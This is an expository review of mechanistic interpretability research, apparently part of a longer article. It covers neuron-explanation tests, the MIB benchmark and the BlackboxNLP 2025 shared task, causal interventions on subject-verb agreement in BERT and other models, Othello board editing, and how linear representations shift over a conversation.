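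The second test changed neurons' values, because a neuron can be active on a concept without the model using that activation. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with 2000, copied the neuron's value from that run into the run with 2023, and checked whether the output changed to 2001. They used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of all descriptions. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted.

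They then replaced larger groups of neurons, starting with those that GPT-4 had most confidently linked to the concept. On most tasks this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. Descriptions involving numbers did better than random, but far worse than picking the neurons whose activity best tracked the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that simpler measure accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% was still hundreds of neurons.

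The intervention results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such descriptions to edit a model. They are weaker evidence that the descriptions are false, because a neuron might matter in a task that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues accept this, though they think each failed task should lower confidence in the descriptions. They also studied only one explanation method and one fairly old model.

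Huang and colleagues blame part of the problem on English. Over 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. They would prefer explanations of groups of neurons, written in something like a programming language. This is close to Hao's case for formal languages.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

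By 2025 there were many methods for locating computations inside language models, but each method's inventors mostly tested it in their own way. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, set common tasks, models and metrics. It has two tracks and uses four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion.

In the circuit localization track, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behavior. In one task, a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave an apple to", and the model should complete it with "Mary". To test a circuit, the evaluators leave it unchanged and replace the values of everything outside it with those from a counterfactual input, a similar sentence with a different answer. If the circuit carries out the behavior,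 the model should still favor "Mary".

The measure is faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual one, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the empty circuit scores "Mary" 2 points below "John", so its *m* is −2. A circuit that scores "Mary" 2.5 points above "John" has a faithfulness of (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

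Faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that scores "Mary" 5.5 higher than the wrong answer has a faithfulness of 1.25, perhaps because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so MIB has two metrics, each computed over circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best and values above 1 on the curve count as errors.

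The causal variable track involves finding where a model stores a particular quantity. For example, a person adding 17 + 25 carries a one from the ones column, but has nothing to carry when adding 30 + 47. If researchers have found the model's "carry" variable, copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect. Existing methods found little in this example, and the model may not add this way.

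In this track, Mueller and colleagues also found that features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, were no better than plain neurons for locating known variables. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each will have a clear meaning. On easy school science questions with the model Gemma-2, the average score for the answer variable was 70% with autoencoder features and 82% with neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which has a built-in advantage because it learns its features from examples of the variable in question.

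MIB also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, an approach descended from Hao's idea. Each method ranks the model's connections, and its score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Testing each connection separately by intervention, the most direct approach, scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random rankings, though on GPT-2's version of the same task it produced some of the most faithful circuits. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may partly explain its low score. Still, a method's good faithfulness score on one model evidently doesn't guarantee that it will find the known circuit in another.

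### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, when Hao was no longer an organizer, BlackboxNLP ran a competition based on both tracks of the MIB benchmark. The call, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), gave participants from mid-May until 1 August to submit results, which the organizers scored on hidden test data.

Four teams entered ten methods, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three of the teams worked on circuits:

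- Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in a report titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores of several existing methods. Their best version averaged four of them.
- A team led by Yaniv Nikankin resampled the data and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. They also replaced the usual greedy selection of connections with an exact optimization.
- Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), whose report has the same main title, scored entire paths from input to output instead of single connections. On GPT-2 they recovered the circuit that earlier researchers had found for the "Mary and John" task.

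Every ranked entry had to cover three inexpensive settings. These are some of the scores from them, with "names" standing for the "Mary and John" task and "choice" for multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2, names | CPR, Qwen-2.5, names | CPR, Qwen-2.5, choice | CMD, GPT-2, names | CMD, Qwen-2.5, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method listed | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
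| Average of four methods (Mondorf and colleagues) | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stable connections (Nikankin's team) | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths (Brunello and colleagues) | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Averaging did best on CPR and stable connections did best overall on CMD, so Arad and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear winner". The gains over earlier methods were modest, and on CMD there was hardly any room for improvement in these settings. Results varied more with larger models. On the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1, Nikankin's method had a CMD of 0.45, while the best earlier method listed had 0.09.

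The fourth team, led by Lea Hirlimann, was the only one in the causal variable track. They added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search and clearly improved its results on a task about facts such as which country a city is in. For Llama-3.1, the average score for the country variable rose from 58% to 70%. But a flexible enough non-linear method can learn to compute a variable that the model itself doesn't use. Arad and colleagues compare this to the old problem of probes that learn the task themselves, and they ask for more controls before anyone trusts the gain. The team reported only one score for the carry variable, 53%, compared with 54% for the original method.

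The competition had too few entrants to establish much about which approach is best. Mondorf's report has nine authors, eight of whom also belonged to Hirlimann's team, so the field was even smaller than the number of teams suggests. Two of the organizers, Arad and Belinkov, were on Nikankin's team, according to the author lists in the proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2025). The hidden test data made the scores hard to game, but BlackboxNLP had also planned to judge entries on novelty, which is a matter of opinion. Many combinations of model and task have no scores, and none of the entries has a score on the model with a known circuit. Nobody compared how much computing power the methods need.

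It is unclear whether this was the workshop's first shared task. BlackboxNLP's 2025 announcement says only that "this edition will also host a shared task". The 2026 call does not list one, but the organizers invited people to repeat published interpretability studies in a Reproducibility Challenge, which had its own track for papers of up to six pages. Participants could choose which study to repeat and what to test, so the challenge was not a shared task in the usual sense.

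The organizers of BlackboxNLP 2026 gave reasons for the challenge that were close to Hao's in 2020. Probes, attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The organizers asked for stronger baselines, tests on new models and data, and experiments to find which parts of a method produce its reported gains. They welcomed negative results. They also pointed to a more encouraging finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that sparse autoencoders are good for steering a model's output if researchers select the right features.

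## Changing the insides of trained language models

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed how easily a probe can find information that a network doesn't need. They used artificial data in which they controlled what mattered for the task, and their probes recovered a property well above chance even when its values were random noise that couldn't have helped the network. Belinkov, who later co-organized the 2023 workshop, reviewed the shortcomings of probing in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

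Causal intervention can give very different results from probing, as Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues found in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it has to agree with "skater". Probes could detect at every layer of BERT whether a word was inside such a clause. The researchers then altered the verb's representation so that it encoded being inside the clause. This made the wrong verb form more likely only when they altered the middle layers, and by at most 14 percentage points.

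### How BERT chooses between "is" and "are"

Hao and Tal Linzen used this technique to study a more basic part of the same problem, how BERT keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural, in the Findings paper shown at the workshop, *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023). BERT fills in blanks, so in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", it should give "is" a higher probability than "are", even though the nearest noun is plural.

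At each of its twelve layers, BERT represents a word by 768 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Hao and Linzen's hypothesis was that a few directions in this space encode subject number, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. They searched for these directions with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. They collected 4,000 representations of subjects and trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, and its weights define a direction.
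2. They erased that direction by setting every representation's coordinate along it to zero.
3. They trained a new probe on what was left, which gave another direction at right angles to the first. They repeated this until they had as many as eight.

To change a subject's number, they moved its representation *h* along these directions. If *λ*ⱼ is its coordinate along direction *b*ⱼ, the new representation is

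*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₖ*b*ₖ)

This turns each coordinate *λ* into (1 − *α*)*λ* and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. Setting *α* to 1 erases the information about grammatical number, and setting it to 2 moves the representation the same distance to the opposite side. Hao and Linzen got the largest effects with *α* = 5, which moves it four times as far to the opposite side. For instance, if "author" had a coordinate of 3 on the singular side, it would move to 12 on the plural side.

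Suppose they do this to "author" at layer 6 in the sentence about the teachers. The representations of the other words stay the same, and BERT computes its remaining layers from the altered input. If BERT relies on these directions, it should now prefer "are". In sentences of this type, it almost always chose the wrong verb when the change was made at any layer from the input up to layer 6. This near-zero accuracy means that BERT treated the subject as having the opposite number, since only removing the information would have left accuracy near 50%.

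In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. In sentences like this, changing "author" had no effect on accuracy, either alone or together with "admires". Hao and Linzen concluded that an extra cue makes BERT spread the information over several positions, so they tried changing every position at once. Over all the test sentences, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention. When they changed every position at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. Changing only the subject at that layer lowered accuracy to 57.5%.

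From layer 10 upward, none of these changes had any effect. Hao and Linzen suspected that this was because they had trained their probes on the subject's position. They trained new probes on the main verb's position, and changing the representation there at layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. The encoding therefore starts at the subject, can spread across the sentence in the middle layers, and ends up at the blank that BERT has to fill.

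Two results suggest that this strong push did not simply damage the representations. BERT's accuracy fell far below 50%, whereas general damage would make it guess and score near 50%. When Hao and Linzen applied the same change to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. When they changed eight random directions instead, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 52.8 on average. The main results also held for 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

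Hao and Linzen argue that the linear encoding determines the choice of verb rather than just influencing it. They contrast this with the weaker effects in earlier studies, including one by Ravfogel and colleagues. The comparison with that study is a little unfair, since it changed clause boundaries, which affect the verb only indirectly. Still, going from 91.7% right to 84.6% wrong is hard to explain unless BERT depends heavily on these directions.

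The authors name two limits. All their sentences follow one template, and in ordinary text the choice of verb may also depend on familiar word combinations or on context. The method can show that a model uses a linear encoding, but not that it doesn't, because the search may have missed the right directions. For example, if they had stopped after their first attempt on the upper layers, BERT would have appeared to have no linear encoding there.

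### The linear board in an Othello model

Kenneth Li and colleagues had found something similar in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small Transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Non-linear probes could recover the position of the discs from the model's representations, but linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to encode the board non-linearly.

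Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same model and found that the problem was the labels used in the earlier probes. Those probes classified squares as black, white or empty, but the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout the game. Non-linear probes reached 98.7% accuracy with the old labels. Linear probes reached 75.0% at best with those labels, but 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty".

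Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model made 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. The earlier study's more elaborate edits, based on non-linear probes, left 0.12. When Nanda and colleagues removed a disc instead of changing its owner, the model made 0.02 errors per position.

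This evidence is unusually clear, partly because Othello has exact rules, which is the advantage Hao sees in formal languages. But the board encoding doesn't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board encoding still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for unedited runs. So the model may have more than one way to find a legal move, even though editing this encoding can control its output.

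### Edits that reveal less about the encoding

Other interventions at the workshop aimed to fix models' mistakes. GPT-2 is better at completing "The Great Barrier Reef is located off the coast of" than the same sentence about "the largest coral reef system in the world", which requires identifying the reef first. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, suspected that the model stores both the reef's name and its location but fails to retrieve the name when given only the description. They converted the words "The Great Barrier Reef" into a vector, using the matrix with which GPT-2 turns representations into word scores, and added it to the output of one attention layer, which raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

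They tried every layer and a range of strengths, and reported the best combination for each model and dataset. On 106 handwritten prompts, the probability of the right word rose by an average of 45% in GPT-2 Small and 68% in GPT-2 Large. On 1,000 automatically generated prompts, it rose by 424% in GPT-2 Small and 204% in GPT-2 Large. Random common words mostly made the predictions worse. On the generated prompts, they helped GPT-2 Large somewhat, though never as much as the relevant words did.

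The biggest percentage gains are small in absolute terms. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right word an average probability of 0.086%, so a 424% increase would leave it below half a percent. The average was no better, at 0.07%, when the prompt named the missing person or thing, so failure to identify it can't be the main problem with those prompts. That explanation fits the handwritten prompts better, because naming the subject raised their average from 8.7% to 15.7%. Since the researchers supplied the missing fact themselves, the experiment shows that GPT-2 can use a vector added from outside, but it doesn't show that the model encodes the intermediate answer that way when it succeeds unaided.

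In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small that produce stereotyped pronouns. The model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". They ran it on "The man said that", copied the output of one attention head into the run on "The nurse said that", and measured how the pronoun probabilities changed. They compared this method with an existing technique for finding circuits and with their own DiffMask+, which learns a small set of heads to swap together. Of the model's 144 heads, five were in the top ten for all three methods.

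Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, whereas an earlier study using different test sentences had found the important heads in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues took this to mean that the choice of data affects which components such methods find.

They then retrained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. These are some of the results, as percentage changes from the original model, with positive numbers for improvements. CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias are two tests of gender bias:

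| Part retrained | Perplexity on ordinary text | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | +4.2 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Ten heads chosen by DiffMask+ | −17.5 | +4.8 | +0.9 |

Choosing the right heads clearly helped on CrowS-Pairs, where the share of cases in which the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence fell from 0.58 to 0.55 (0.5 would be neutral). On WinoBias, the chosen heads did no better than random ones. Chintam and colleagues think the two tests may measure different forms of bias, which the model could represent in different places. Their results support the idea that editing a few components can change a behavior. They provide little evidence about linear encoding, because retraining a head can change it in many ways at once.

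The 2023 evidence that features are both linear and editable comes mainly from subject number and Othello boards, where the right answer is clear and each feature has only two or three values. Timothee Mickus and Raúl Vázquez were more doubtful about geometry in *Why Bother with Geometry?*, a paper in the same BlackboxNLP proceedings. They split the representations of translation models into sums of parts and found that the resulting measurements varied greatly between training runs. They concluded that similar training doesn't guarantee similar representation spaces.

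### Larger models since 2023

All these experiments used BERT, GPT-2 or the small Othello model, and BERT and GPT-2 were already several years old in 2023. The broader claim that networks encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. The hypothesis has held up well for subject number in larger models.

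Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. A single direction in the late layers of each model controlled agreement between subject and verb. Schiffman measured how often a model leaned further toward plural verbs after a plural subject than after a singular one, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Keeping only this direction gave scores of at least 0.91, and reversing it gave scores of at most 0.10. For "The key next to the cabinets", reversal cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman reversed the direction while GPT-2 Medium was writing freely, the model produced "all men is created equal".

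Schiffman's work also addresses the worry that models vary between training runs. Three tiny Transformers trained on the same artificial task used almost unrelated directions, but the information along those directions matched nearly perfectly. The directions in one model may therefore be useless in another even if both do the same thing.

Controlling the model's behavior on a task with several steps took more than one direction. In the "Mary and John" task, where the model has to name the person who receives something, Schiffman could reverse the answer by changing 7 to 21 dimensions at the end of the sentence. Deleting those dimensions left the behavior mostly intact, so the model had other ways to reach the answer. To disable the behavior, Schiffman had to remove between 16 and 143 dimensions at two places in the sentence.

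Hao and Linzen's method assumes that singular and plural are mirror images, and newer work casts some doubt on this. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into separate features. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect. Doing the same with singular features worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark. They got similar results with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. A single direction could fit either account, because subjects with and without a mark would also form two groups along a line. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that only some of the features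 that mark plural nouns in Pythia affect the verb, another case of information that is present but unused.

Researchers have also become stricter about checking what an intervention changes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes tests on Wikipedia sentences, which are more natural than Hao and Linzen's template. Separate probes check whether the intervention has fully changed the subject's number and left other information, such as the number of a nearby noun, unchanged. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests the connection between subject and verb more directly, in a two-layer Transformer trained on simple sentences. A probe identified the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. In three training runs, blocking the one attention link from subject to verb lowered the model's accuracy to about 50%.

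The most serious challenge to the linear picture concerns more abstract features. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true from false answers in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In some prompts, they told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the direction would not merely track which answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start, the answer "no" to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) was on the factual side, but by the end "yes" was. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on the same side.

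This happened even when the model hadn't written the conversation itself, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations may shift as the model takes on a role. The direction may also have encoded something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. In either case, a direction identified in one context may mean something else in another, and pushing a model along it can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Hao and Linzen found their directions in isolated sentences, so the meaning of those directions could in principle change with context too. Subject number is probably more stable than truth, though, since Schiffman's direction kept working as the models wrote new text.
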